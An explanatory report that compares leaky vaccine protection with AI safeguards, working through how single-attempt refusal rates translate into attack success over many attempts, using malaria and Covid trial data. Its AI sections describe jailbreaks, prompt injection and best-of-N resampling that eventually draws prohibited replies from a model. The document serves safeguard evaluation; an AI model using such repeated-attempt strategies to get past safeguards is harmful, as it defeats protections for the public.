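# Leaky vaccines and AI safeguards: can refusal rates be adjusted for the number of attacks?

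## Leaky protection, all-or-nothing protection and how refusals are counted

A leaky vaccine reduces but does not eliminate a person's chance of infection at each exposure, meaning each contact with a pathogen that could cause infection. Each exposure is another chance for the protection to fail, so the same leaky vaccine looks more effective where people are exposed once a year than where they are exposed once a week. Epidemiologists have known about this effect since at least the 1980s, and it still complicates how they interpret vaccine trials and forecast epidemics.

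AI developers measure protection in much the same way. Their chatbots and software agents have safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving prohibited help or obeying an attacker. These include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and banning accounts. A common test sends the system a set of harmful requests, once each, and counts how many get through. If one in a hundred does, the developer can report that the safeguards block 99% of attacks. But a real attacker may try once and give up, or write a program that tries ten thousand times. The question is whether the result for single attempts can be converted into the risk at a given number of attempts, and what information that would require.

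No published work seems to compare vaccines and AI safeguards explicitly in this way, so the comparison here draws on two separate literatures and is only as reliable as the evidence in each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest published parallel. It likens mixing AI test results for different numbers of attempts to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

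### Two ways for a vaccine to be 90% effective

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which infection or disease is lower among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. Different kinds of protection can produce the same figure. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) describes the two extremes. With all-or-nothing protection, a vaccine with 90% efficacy protects nine people in ten completely and does nothing for the tenth. With leaky protection, it cuts everyone's risk by 90% at every exposure. In *Assessment of the protective efficacy of vaccines* (1984), Peter Smith, Laura Rodrigues and Paul Fine worked out what each kind would look like in trial data.

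If everyone in a trial were exposed exactly once, leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines would be indistinguishable, but the difference grows quickly with more exposures. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) gives the example of a leaky vaccine that halves the risk of infection at each exposure. The example assumes that every exposure would infect an unprotected person. The vaccine then protects about half of the people with about one exposure, but only about 0.2% (0.5 to the ninth power) of those with about nine, because it has to work all nine times. An all-or-nothing vaccine that works in half its recipients would protect half of both groups.

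For most vaccines, nobody knows whether protection is closer to leaky or all-or-nothing. Finding out takes long follow-up with repeated and known exposures, as in experiments that deliberately expose volunteers, and Lee and colleagues note that such data are very hard to get. They simulated an epidemic in which each early case infects 2.5 other people and which, without a vaccine, reaches 90% of the population. Vaccinating half the population beforehand with a 60% effective vaccine cut the total infected to 50% if the vaccine was all-or-nothing, and to 63% if it was leaky. The two vaccines slowed the spread about equally at first, and the gap opened only as infections built up, so it would not have been visible in early data.

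This report uses separate names for two measures of efficacy. Per-exposure efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the chance of infection at a single exposure. Cumulative efficacy is one minus the ratio of the infected share of the vaccinated group to that of the unvaccinated group, where the infected share is the fraction of a group infected by the end of the study. Epidemiologists usually call the infected share the "attack rate", but this report avoids that term because it could be confused with the "attack success rate" of AI testing.

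### From one exposure to many

Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models*, connect the two measures by treating each exposure as an independent chance of infection. If an exposure infects an unvaccinated person with probability y, that person escapes infection from one exposure with probability 1 − y and from all n exposures with probability (1 − y)^n. The chance of infection after n exposures is therefore 1 − (1 − y)^n. A leaky vaccine with per-exposure efficacy e reduces y to y(1 − e), so the chance becomes 1 − (1 − y(1 − e))^n.

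With y at 10% and e at 70%, cumulative efficacy is 70% after one exposure, 59.7% after ten and 48.1% after twenty. It falls, even though the vaccine has not changed, because the unvaccinated group is running out of people to infect. Ten exposures infect 65% of that group and twenty infect 88%, while the vaccinated group goes from 26% to 46% and still has many people left to infect. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. It does not affect the cumulative efficacy of an all-or-nothing vaccine, because the people the vaccine fails to protect are infected at the same rate as the unvaccinated, so the ratio between the two groups is the same for any n.

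In a field trial no one fixes the number of exposures, and luck gives some people many and others none. The usual treatment replaces n with an average. Let L be the expected number of infecting exposures per person over the study, meaning exposures that would infect someone without the vaccine. It equals the force of infection (the rate at which unprotected people become infected, per unit of time) multiplied by the length of the study. If these exposures arrive at random and independently, the chance that a person has none is exp(−L), and the infected share of the unvaccinated group is 1 − exp(−L). Edlefsen treats a leaky vaccine as a filter that stops each would-be infection with a fixed probability. If that probability is e, the expected number that get past the filter is (1 − e)L, and the infected share of the vaccinated group is 1 − exp(−(1 − e)L). Putting the two shares into the definition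 gives:

cumulative efficacy = 1 − (1 − exp(−(1 − e)L)) / (1 − exp(−L))

For a vaccine with a per-exposure efficacy of 90%, this comes to about 90% when L is 0.1, 85% when L is 1 and 37% when L is 10. An all-or-nothing vaccine that protects 90% of people stays at 90% for every value of L. The formula depends only on the product of time and intensity, so a ten-year trial in one district and a one-year trial in a district with ten times the transmission should give the same result.

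### Why the choice of statistic matters

Part of that fall from 90% to 37% comes from counting infected people at the end of the trial. A trial can instead divide the number of infections by the total time people spent at risk, stopping each person's clock at infection. Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators*, explain what each choice measures. With a constant force of infection λ and a study of length T, the average time at risk in the unvaccinated group is (1 − exp(−λT))/λ. Dividing the infected share, 1 − exp(−λT), by that time gives a rate of λ. The same calculation gives (1 − e)λ for a leaky vaccine. The ratio of the vaccinated rate to the unvaccinated rate is therefore 1 − e however long the study runs, provided everyone in the population runs the same risk.

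Rates have the opposite problem when the vaccine is all-or-nothing. Fully protected people stay in the group at risk and keep adding time to the denominator, while unprotected people drop out as they are infected, so efficacy appears to rise. The table shows the calculation for a 90% vaccine of each kind.

| Expected infecting exposures (L) | Unvaccinated people infected | Leaky, from infected shares | Leaky, from rates | All-or-nothing, from infected shares | All-or-nothing, from rates |
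|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 90% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 84.9% | 90% | 90% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 36.8% | 90% | 90% | 98.9% |

When infections are rare, all the measures agree closely, as Fay and colleagues show in general and the top row shows for this case. They also give a formula for moving from one to the other. In the leaky case it recovers per-exposure efficacy from the two infected shares:

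per-exposure efficacy = 1 − ln(1 − infected share of vaccinated) / ln(1 − infected share of unvaccinated)

For the middle row, where the infected shares are 9.5% and 63.2%, it gives 90%. It also works in theory for the bottom row, but only about one unvaccinated person in 22,000 escapes infection there. A trial of ordinary size would probably have nobody uninfected in that group, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Once nearly everyone without protection has been infected, the comparison group provides almost no information about how much exposure there was.

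Epidemiologists do make corrections of this kind. Middleton and colleagues, extending earlier work by Eunha Shim and Alison Galvani, calculate the per-exposure efficacy that would have produced a trial's cumulative efficacy. In one scenario, a measured efficacy of 30% corresponds to 51% per exposure. A model that uses the 30% directly predicts that 82% of the population will catch the disease, while one that uses the corrected figure predicts 68%. The method requires a good guess at the conditions of the original trial. It also requires knowing whether the vaccine is leaky or all-or-nothing, and mistaking one for the other causes its largest errors.

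Switching to rates does not remove the whole problem either. Gomes, Gordon and Lalloo (2016), in *Clinical trials*, plotted results for tuberculosis, rotavirus and malaria vaccines against local incidence and found that efficacy was still lower where disease was more common. They could reproduce this pattern by assuming that some people were at higher risk than others.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and repeated attempts

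For AI safeguards, the basic event is a refusal, in which a model declines to give help that its developer prohibits. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported "harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5, based on single-turn requests, meaning one message and one reply. It also reported how often the model refused harmless requests by mistake, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless. It tested longer conversations separately. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also evaluated robustness to prompt injection separately.

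A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. It may be role-play, a translation or a string of characters found by a computer search. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain, and an attacker can reuse it. In prompt injection, the victim is whoever an AI agent is working for. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them.

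For all of these, the per-attempt block rate is the share of single attacks that fail. Testers more often publish the complement, the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this name is slightly misleading, because the figure usually counts goals rather than attacks. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular prohibited question. With one try per goal, the two counts are the same. With k tries, the tester counts a goal as achieved if any of them works, and the result is the rate of success within k attempts, written ASR@k.

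Suppose that safeguards work like a leaky vaccine and block 99% of attempts on every goal, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is 0.99^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and over 99.9% for a thousand. Now suppose that safeguards work like an all-or-nothing vaccine, so that attempts always succeed on 1% of goals and never succeed on the other 99%. A test with one attempt per goal would give the same 99% block rate, but the chance of success would still be 1% after a thousand attempts, because repetition doesn't change the outcome on either kind of goal.

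A 90% leaky vaccine lets through an average of one infection in ten exposures that would otherwise infect, and a safeguard with a 99% block rate lets through an average of one successful attack in a hundred attempts. The chance of at least one failure is therefore similar, at about 65% for the vaccine and 63% for the safeguard. Under leaky protection, the expected number of failures is what matters. A defender can keep it steady only by cutting the failure rate in proportion to the growth in attempts, so a thousandfold increase in attempts requires a failure rate a thousand times lower.

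Researchers have mixed up these quantities in print. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% on a model and a rival scored 31%. The higher score used the best of 392 responses for each goal, while the lower one used a single response. If each response has even a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison could not show which method was better, because the number of tries might have explained the gap.

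Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran what may be the simplest test of repetition. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, an AI grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and one author's informal reading put the share at 42%. A uniform 0.7% chance of success per response would explain both results, since it gives a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and about a 70% chance of no successes across 50 single tries. Both results would also fit a split in which half the requests succeed a few per cent of the time and the rest never do. The published totals cannot distinguish between these two explanations, which lead to very different forecasts for 10,000 tries.

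In the same experiment, a cruder check that looked only for stock phrases of refusal counted all 50 requests as successes, because by the hundredth try every request had drawn at least one reply without such a phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent. Grading errors accumulate over attempts just as real failures do. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would wrongly flag 63% of goals that each drew 100 independent harmless replies. Partly for this reason, Nguyen and colleagues want testers to validate their graders and to publish a curve of success against the number of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which introduces a forecasting method named SABER, likewise treats success over many tries as a better guide to operational risk than success on one.

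### What corresponds to what

| Vaccine studies | AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Person | Attack goal |
| Exposure | Attempt |
| Infection | Successful attack |
| Infected share at the end of the study | Success within k attempts |
| Unvaccinated group | The same model without safeguards |
| Per-exposure efficacy | Proportion by which safeguards cut the chance of success at one attempt |
| Leaky protection | Safeguards cut the chance of success on every goal by the same proportion |
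| All-or-nothing protection | Safeguards always stop attacks on some goals and never on the rest |

A vaccine trial always measures efficacy relative to an unvaccinated group, but a refusal rate is usually an absolute figure with no comparison group. The block rate equals per-exposure efficacy only if the model without safeguards would have given the prohibited help every time. Suppose the task is hard enough that it would have given a useful answer on only half of the attempts. Then a 99% block rate, or 1% success, corresponds to an efficacy of 98%. Part of the block rate comes from the model's own limits, and that part can disappear when a more capable model replaces the old one behind the same safeguards.

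If the unprotected model complies every time, it fails at the first attempt. The comparison group then matches the bottom row of the vaccine table from the start, and only the protected model's rate of attack success within k attempts is informative. Evaluators can therefore see how risk grows with volume by counting attempts, without needing an unprotected model.

The number of attempts also needs a unit, because an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one goal is in a different position from 1,000 people who each try one goal once. Across a whole deployment, a 99% block rate and a million attempts imply about 10,000 successes, as long as the attempts resemble those in the test. This expected total is the same under leaky and all-or-nothing protection, even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes are distributed differently. Under leaky protection, attempts on any goal can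 succeed, so a persistent attacker will probably get through. Under all-or-nothing protection, every success comes from the same few goals, so a defender who finds and fixes them has solved most of the problem.

### What a conversion has to assume

Whether the block rate changes with the number of attacks is easily confused with whether risk grows when the block rate stays the same. The block rate might fall because an attacker learns from failures, or rise because the operator notices the traffic and closes the account. Under leaky protection, risk grows even at a constant block rate, because each additional attack has some chance of succeeding. Vaccine researchers face the same confusion when efficacy falls during a trial. Immunity may really be waning, or, as Middleton and colleagues warn, depletion of susceptibles may make it appear to wane while each person's protection stays constant.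 Real waning may call for a booster, but apparent waning does not.

The simple conversion, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success at one attempt and k is the number of attempts, rests on four assumptions. One is that attempts are independent. This fails if the model's settings make it give the same reply to the same words every time, because a thousand identical requests then amount to one. Most chatbots add some randomness to each reply, so repeating a request can help the attacker, but how much has to be measured. Another assumption is that risk is equal across goals. The all-or-nothing example violates this completely, and real sets of goals presumably fall somewhere between equal risk and all-or-nothing.

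The formula applies only if the attack and the defence both stay as they were in the test. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their version with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. They caution that it may not describe adaptive attackers, who use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Pathogens can also adapt by evolving, but an attacker can read the model's reply and improve the wording of the next attempt within seconds.

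Finally, adjusting for exposure requires knowing how much exposure each group had. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, rank efficacy measures by how much information they require, and those that count exposures require the most. Their example is a trial with 5,000 people in each group and a vaccine that halves the risk per exposure. Because the vaccinated people know they have had the vaccine, they feel safe and double their contacts. They have 2,000 exposures and 100 infections, against 1,000 exposures and 100 infections in the unvaccinated group. Comparing infections per person gives an efficacy of zero, while comparing infections per exposure gives the correct 50%.

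The same paper gives a real example, a whooping-cough vaccine trial from the 1930s, in which two ways of measuring efficacy gave very different results. The trial recorded 52 cases among vaccinated children and 348 among the others, and comparing the rates in the two groups gave an efficacy of 85%. Among children with a known exposure in their own household, 29 of 83 vaccinated and 143 of 160 unvaccinated children fell ill, which gives 61%. Leaky protection would produce such a gap because exposure is heavier in a shared home, although Halloran and colleagues also refer readers to possible biological reasons. AI testers in the laboratory have an advantage over those researchers because they make every attempt themselves and can count them. The operator of a public chatbot has a log of messages, but the log does not by itself show which messages come from the same attacker or are part of an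 attempt at the same goal.

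## The RTS,S malaria vaccine at eleven African sites

RTS,S is a vaccine against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes more than 90% of malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. It prompts the immune system to attack the form of the parasite that a mosquito injects, before the parasite reaches the blood and causes illness. The protection is partial. At some sites in the vaccine's main trial, malaria was rare, while at others an unvaccinated child could expect several bouts a year. This range of exposure makes the trial a good place to look for the fall in efficacy that leaky protection can produce.

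The Phase 3 trial of RTS,S, the last large test before approval, enrolled 15,459 infants and young children at 11 sites in seven countries. Researchers randomly gave each child either RTS,S or a vaccine against another disease. They counted a case of clinical malaria when a family brought in a child who had a fever and more than 5,000 parasites per cubic millimetre of blood. *Force of infection* (Kaslow, 2021) gives the results for children who were 5 to 17 months old when they joined. Over 12 months, efficacy was 51.3% overall (95% confidence interval 47.5% to 54.9%). It was 83.0% at Kilifi in Kenya, where transmission was low, and 44.0% at Nanoro in Burkina Faso, where transmission was high.

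The interval for Nanoro runs from 36.8% to 50.3%, and the interval for Kilifi runs from 37.2% to 95.4%, so the Kilifi interval contains nearly all of the Nanoro one. The Kilifi interval is wide because the site had very few cases. Zhao, Milligan and Cheung (2026) re-analysed 18 months of the trial's data in *Modeling time-varying efficacy of RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine across trial settings*. They list 1,306 episodes among 580 children in Burkina Faso, and 13 among 510 children at the Kenyan site with the least malaria, which must be Kilifi.

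### Kaslow's three curves

To compare sites, Kaslow needed to estimate the force of infection at each. He used the incidence of malaria among control infants, who joined the trial at 6 to 12 weeks old and were a separate group from the older children whose efficacy he was studying. If a site happened to have unusually many cases among its older control children, the vaccine's measured efficacy there would rise. If the same children had supplied the exposure figure, it would have risen too, and efficacy could have appeared to increase with exposure by chance alone. Incidence is an imperfect measure of the force of infection, though, because it leaves out infections that cause no illness.

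Kaslow considered three curves for how efficacy changes with the force of infection. In the first, efficacy is constant. In the second, it falls linearly. In the third, it falls with the logarithm of the force of infection, so each tenfold increase lowers efficacy by the same number of percentage points. He illustrated the curves with a force of infection between 0.03 and 3.5 a year and efficacy between 83% and 44%. Over that range, the logarithmic curve falls about 19 points per tenfold increase. The table adds the leaky formula for infected shares, with a per-exposure efficacy of 83% and a year of follow-up.

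| Force of infection (per year) | Constant | Straight line | Logarithmic | Leaky formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 80% | 64% | 81% |
| 1 | 83% | 72% | 54% | 75% |
| 3.5 | 83% | 44% | 44% | 54% |

The logarithmic curve fitted the malaria results best, accounting for 81% of the variation in efficacy between sites (R-squared = 0.81, p = 0.006). Kaslow took this as a sign that the force of infection helps determine efficacy, but warned that the link might be indirect or due to chance. His analysis left out age, season, other infections and access to healthcare, and he said he meant it to prompt better studies rather than settle the question.

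His results for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, were weaker. For the vaccine Rotarix, across ten countries, a straight line fitted best, but its R-squared was only 0.39 and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Mexico was an outlier, with 94.9% efficacy despite a high incidence. When Kaslow removed it, R-squared rose to 0.63 and the p-value fell to 0.045. For a second vaccine, RotaTeq, efficacy had no relationship with the incidence of rotavirus illness of any severity (p = 0.98). When he measured exposure by severe illness instead, which also let him include more settings, R-squared was 0.67 (p = 0.08). For both vaccines, the relationship appeared only after he changed the analysis. A real effect would also have been harder to see than for malaria, because exposure varied less than tenfold between the rotavirus settings and more than a hundredfold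 between the malaria sites.

### Can leakiness explain the fall?

At a force of infection of 3.5 a year, the leaky formula reduces an efficacy of 83% to about 54%. That is well above the 44% to which efficacy fell, and it lies outside Nanoro's confidence interval. But the 83% is itself uncertain. A per-exposure efficacy of 78%, which is well within Kilifi's confidence interval, would bring the formula's result down to 44%. The two extreme sites therefore cannot rule out leakiness. The shape of the decline is better evidence against it, because efficacy drops slowly at first under the leaky formula, while much of the drop in Kaslow's best-fitting curve occurs where malaria is rare.

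A more basic objection is that the formula applies to the share of children infected, while the trial's 51.3% is based on incidence rates. The European Medicines Agency's assessment of the vaccine, EMA (2015), shows that these rates count every episode. Vaccinated children had 0.63 episodes per year at risk and control children had 1.23. A child who fell ill rejoined the count 14 days later, so the control group did not run out of children to infect. In a uniform population, a leaky vaccine that blocks 83% of infections would therefore prevent about 83% of episodes at both Kilifi and Nanoro, so leakiness alone does not predict a fall in efficacy.

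The same assessment shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. Counting only each child's first episode, the trial's investigators had reported an efficacy of 54.6%, using a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of vaccinated and control children at the same site and the same point in follow-up. At the agency's request, the manufacturer recalculated efficacy from the same children and cases by dividing first episodes by total time at risk, and got 43.4%. The gap probably arose because control children in the most dangerous places stopped being counted early, so most of the remaining control time came from safer places.

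### How solid is the fall?

The trial's investigators were less sure than Kaslow that transmission mattered. According to EMA, an early analysis of first episodes among the first 6,000 children found no significant difference in efficacy between sites after 12 months (p = 0.455). *Efficacy and Safety of the RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine during 18 Months* (RTS,S Clinical Trials Partnership, 2014) then examined all episodes over 18 months. Efficacy varied significantly between sites, from 40% to 77%, but differences in transmission did not account for the variation (p = 0.66). When the analysis included every child who had received at least one dose, the differences between sites were no longer significant (p = 0.81).

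The disagreement may come partly from the difference in methods. The Partnership analysed individual children's records, so sites with few cases had little influence. Kaslow drew a curve through the site estimates, apparently without weighting them, so Kilifi's handful of cases counted as much as Nanoro's hundreds.

Other data on RTS,S make it likely that the fall is real. *Efficacy of RTS,S malaria vaccines* pooled earlier, smaller trials with 4,453 participants and also counted all episodes. Efficacy was 60% where 10% of local children carried the parasite, 41% where 20% did, and 4% where 70% did. *Heterogeneity in disease risk induces falling vaccine protection with rising disease incidence* (Margheri, Rebelo and Gomes, 2016) tabulates later results from the Phase 3 trial, when overall efficacy had dropped to 28%. Efficacy was between 33% and 66% at the six sites with fewer than 20 cases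 per 100 child-years, and between 18% and 31% at the other five, which all had more than 45.

### Uneven responses to the vaccine

If leakiness in a uniform population cannot produce the fall, perhaps differences between people can. White, Griffin and colleagues (2010), in *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*, worked through this question while the trial was still under way. They let per-exposure efficacy vary from person to person and compare four patterns with the same average. Two are the leaky and all-or-nothing extremes, and the other two lie between them:

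- Leaky-or-nothing: some people have partial protection and the rest have none.
- Beta: protection varies continuously from person to person, following a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The SABER method mentioned earlier uses the same family for attack goals.

If x is one person's per-exposure efficacy and L is again the expected number of infecting exposures, that person escapes infection with probability exp(−(1 − x)L). Averaging this over the vaccinated group gives the share that escapes. White and colleagues prove that, for a given average efficacy, a leaky vaccine always leaves the most people infected and an all-or-nothing vaccine the fewest.

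The table gives an example of each pattern with an average efficacy of 45%, the figure White and colleagues use. In the leaky-or-nothing example, three-quarters of people have 60% protection and the rest have none. In the beta example, which has shape parameters of 0.45 and 0.55, many people have close to full protection or close to none. All the figures are for first infections.

| Pattern of protection | From infected shares, L = 1 | From infected shares, L = 3.5 | From rates, L = 1 | From rates, L = 3.5 |
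|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 33% | 12% | 45% | 45% |
| Leaky-or-nothing | 36% | 17% | 48% | 51% |
| Beta | 39% | 27% | 51% | 61% |
| All-or-nothing | 45% | 45% | 56% | 75% |

The two intermediate patterns give results between those of the extremes. As transmission rises, efficacy under these patterns falls when calculated from the shares of people infected and rises when calculated from rates. Rate-based efficacy does not fall under any of the four patterns, so uneven responses to the vaccine would have partly hidden a decline like the one between Kilifi and Nanoro.

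White and colleagues think RTS,S is leaky, though perhaps more so in some children than in others. In one earlier trial, nearly all the vaccinated children became infected at some point, which would not happen if a large group had complete and lasting protection.

### Unequal exposure

Mosquitoes bite some people far more than others, depending on where they live, whether they sleep under a net and how they smell. White and colleagues show that this can lower a rate-based efficacy even when the vaccine works equally well in everyone. They use a rule of thumb that 20% of people receive 80% of the bites. Most of the heavily bitten people become infected with or without the vaccine, and many of the others avoid infection either way, so the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups look more alike.

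If bites follow this pattern and a leaky vaccine has a true efficacy of 45%, the efficacy estimated from rates of first infection is 42% when L averages 0.1, 31% when it averages 1 and 37% when it averages 3.5. The estimate partly recovers at the highest average because heavily bitten people are infected early and are no longer counted, so most of the remaining time at risk belongs to people whose exposure is low and fairly similar.

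Margheri and colleagues argue that unequal risk explains the fall in efficacy across the Phase 3 trial's sites. They found that simple leaky models gave curves far too shallow to match the site results, and that varying individual risk made the curves steeper. But the variation has to be extreme to match the trial, where efficacy fell from 66% at Kilifi to 18% at Nanoro. In their malaria model, a child who falls ill leaves the count for a month on average and then returns. Under the 80/20 pattern, that model lowers an efficacy of 66% to only about 62% at an average force of infection of one a year. Their steepest curve assumes a variance in risk of 300, whereas the 80/20 pattern has a variance of about 2 when average risk is set to 1.

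Counting every episode largely removes the effect of unequal exposure. Among both heavily and rarely bitten children, the vaccinated have 55% as many episodes as the unvaccinated, so the overall ratio is also 55%. The trial removed children from the count for only 14 days after each episode, so the effect should be even smaller than in the model. Unequal exposure may well have lowered the figures for first episodes, but it is a poor explanation for a steep fall in the figures for all episodes.

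### Immunity in the control group

The calculations so far assume that a bout of malaria leaves a child as vulnerable as before, but children gradually become immune through repeated infection. Control children have more infections than vaccinated children, so they build up this immunity sooner, and sooner still where transmission is high. Their rate of illness then drops towards that of the vaccinated group, so measured efficacy falls even if the vaccine still blocks the same share of infections.

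Bell, Gyaase and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Background malaria incidence and parasitemia during the three-dose RTS,S/AS01 vaccination series*, using data on 2,427 children from trial sites in Ghana, Malawi and Gabon. They looked only at each child's first case after vaccination, to exclude immunity acquired from earlier cases during the trial. They estimated the background incidence around each child's home from ecological data. The median was 2.3 cases a year at the Ghanaian site and 0.3 or less at the other two. Efficacy against the first case did not clearly vary with background incidence. Children in high-incidence areas did not produce fewer antibodies in response to the vaccine, which counts against a competing explanation. Bell and colleagues conclude that immunity in the control group is probably a major reason for the lower efficacy at high-transmission sites.

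The result also counts against unequal exposure, which should have lowered efficacy against first cases in Ghana. However, there were only three sites, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none. Natural immunity also takes time to build up. Over the first 12 months of the whole trial, efficacy was 54.6% against first episodes and 51.3% against all episodes. This small gap suggests that natural immunity had little effect on average, although its effect could have been larger at places like Nanoro. Natural immunity is a more convincing explanation for the results over several years.

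### Waning and other differences

Protection from RTS,S fades quickly. The Partnership reports that the vaccine reduced malaria by 68% in the first six months after the third dose, 41% in the next six and 26% in the six after that. Zhao and colleagues, who fitted a more flexible curve, estimate that efficacy starts between 70% and 95% and levels off at 20% to 40% by about the tenth month. Estimated efficacy stayed higher throughout in the pooled data from the six sites with the least malaria.

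Waning alone would not make efficacy differ between sites. If protection faded at the same speed everywhere and malaria cases were spread evenly through the year, every site would show the same average efficacy. If only first episodes were counted, waning would even make efficacy look higher at high-transmission sites, because first episodes there come early, while the vaccine is strong. Seasonality could make efficacy differ. In Burkina Faso most malaria occurs between June and December, so efficacy there depends on how recently the children were vaccinated when the rainy season began. Natural immunity can also look like waning, and Zhao and colleagues point out that their curves combine the two. Exposure may also strengthen protection, if parasites that the vaccine intercepts act as a natural booster.

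The sites also differed in ways unrelated to transmission, and researchers could randomize who received the vaccine but not where children lived. At Manhiça in Mozambique, some vaccine had been stored at the wrong temperature, so the investigators excluded all 996 older children there from the main analysis, which therefore covers ten sites. Two other sites handed out bed nets late. Average antibody levels after vaccination varied more than twofold between sites but did not explain the differences in protection (p = 0.24). Children with moderate anaemia at the start had less protection than others (p = 0.04).

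### One safeguard under several pressures

An AI developer may also run one safeguard in several places, such as a public chatbot that few people attack and a test in which specialists attack it constantly. If the safeguard does worse under heavier attack, the malaria results suggest checking how failures were counted before attributing the difference to volume. Under any leaky safeguard, the chance of success within k attempts rises with k, but the success rate per attempt should stay level. This assumes that attempts are independent and that testers keep attacking a goal after achieving it, as the malaria researchers kept following children who had recovered. If the success rate per attempt also rises, something other than leakiness is the cause. The heavier attackers may be more skilled, may be learning from their failures or may have chosen easier goals.

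Testers also introduce a bias if they stop attacking a goal after their first success. The easiest goals drop out early, so most later attempts target the hard ones. The success rate per attempt then falls, and the safeguard seems to improve as the attacks continue.

Tests under light pressure also give imprecise results, as the Kilifi site did. Suppose a safeguard fails on 5 of 500 single attempts, each at a different goal. The estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. Even if every attempt is independent and every goal equally hard, the forecast chance of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts ranges from 28% to 90%.

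The comparison group can also change during an AI test. If a developer measures a filter by comparing a model with and without it, but retrains the model to refuse more during the test, attacks on the unfiltered version will fail more often. The filter will then seem to add less protection, much as RTS,S did once children in the control group had become partly immune.

A vaccine can also prevent many cases where its relative efficacy is low. Over the first 20 months of the malaria trial, the vaccine prevented between 37 and 2,365 cases per 1,000 vaccinated children, depending on the site, and EMA notes that the benefit was greatest where transmission was high. A safeguard may likewise stop the most attacks where the percentage it stops is lowest, so a developer deciding where to deploy it needs the number of attacks stopped as well as the rate.

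AI evaluators can also run an experiment that was impossible in the malaria trial. They can keep the model, the attacker and the set of goals the same, and randomly assign how many attempts each goal receives. Any difference in the results beyond chance would then be due to the number of attempts.

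## Covid-19 in Connecticut prisons: protection when exposure is known

The malaria researchers could estimate children's exposure from how much malaria there was nearby. In HIV vaccine trials, researchers usually know when a participant becomes infected but not how many exposures came before. Many participants have no exposures, while others have several. Edlefsen worked out how this missing information can distort the results for a leaky vaccine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers had a rare chance to track exposure more closely in Connecticut's prisons, because the authorities knew who shared a cell with whom and who had tested positive.

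### How unrecorded exposure distorts a trial

Edlefsen's example assumes that every exposure infects an unvaccinated person. A vaccine that halves the risk at each exposure then leaves only 0.2% of vaccinated people uninfected after nine exposures. Efficacy falls much less if exposures are less dangerous. If each exposure has a 10% chance of infecting an unvaccinated person, nine exposures infect 61% of unvaccinated people and 37% of vaccinated people. Cumulative efficacy is then 40%, compared with 50% after a single exposure.

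An HIV trial counts only first infections, so people with many exposures tend to leave the uninfected group early. They leave faster on placebo than on the vaccine, so the uninfected people in the two trial arms gradually stop being comparable. In Edlefsen's main example, 5% of participants are at high risk. During the trial, 36% of these participants become infected on placebo and 20% on the vaccine. Among the others, 4% become infected on placebo and 2% on the vaccine. If each arm starts with 100 people, five of them at high risk, about 4.0 high-risk people remain uninfected in the vaccine arm at the end and 3.2 in the placebo arm.

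The hazard ratio compares only people who are still uninfected. In this example it starts at 0.50, as it should for a vaccine that halves the risk, and ends at 0.527. Efficacy appears to fall from 50% to 47%, although the vaccine works as well as it did on the first day. Edlefsen repeated the calculation with more exposure for the high-risk participants.

| Expected infecting exposures per high-risk participant | Hazard ratio at the start | Hazard ratio at the end | Apparent efficacy at the end |
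|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 46% |

The distortion is greatest at about three exposures. By the end of that trial, 95% of the high-risk people on placebo have been infected, but 22% of those on the vaccine are still uninfected, and they keep adding infections to the vaccinated group. With ten exposures, nearly all the high-risk people in both groups have been infected, so the comparison is again between similar people.

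The same drift can mislead someone comparing two AI safeguards if testers stop attacking each goal once they achieve it. Suppose that under the old safeguard, attacks succeed 10% of the time on 5% of the goals and 0.1% of the time on the rest, and that a new safeguard halves both rates. On the first attempt, attacks succeed half as often against the new safeguard. On the twenty-first attempt, they succeed only 13% less often on the remaining goals, because testers have already achieved most of the easy goals under the old safeguard, while many remain under the new one.

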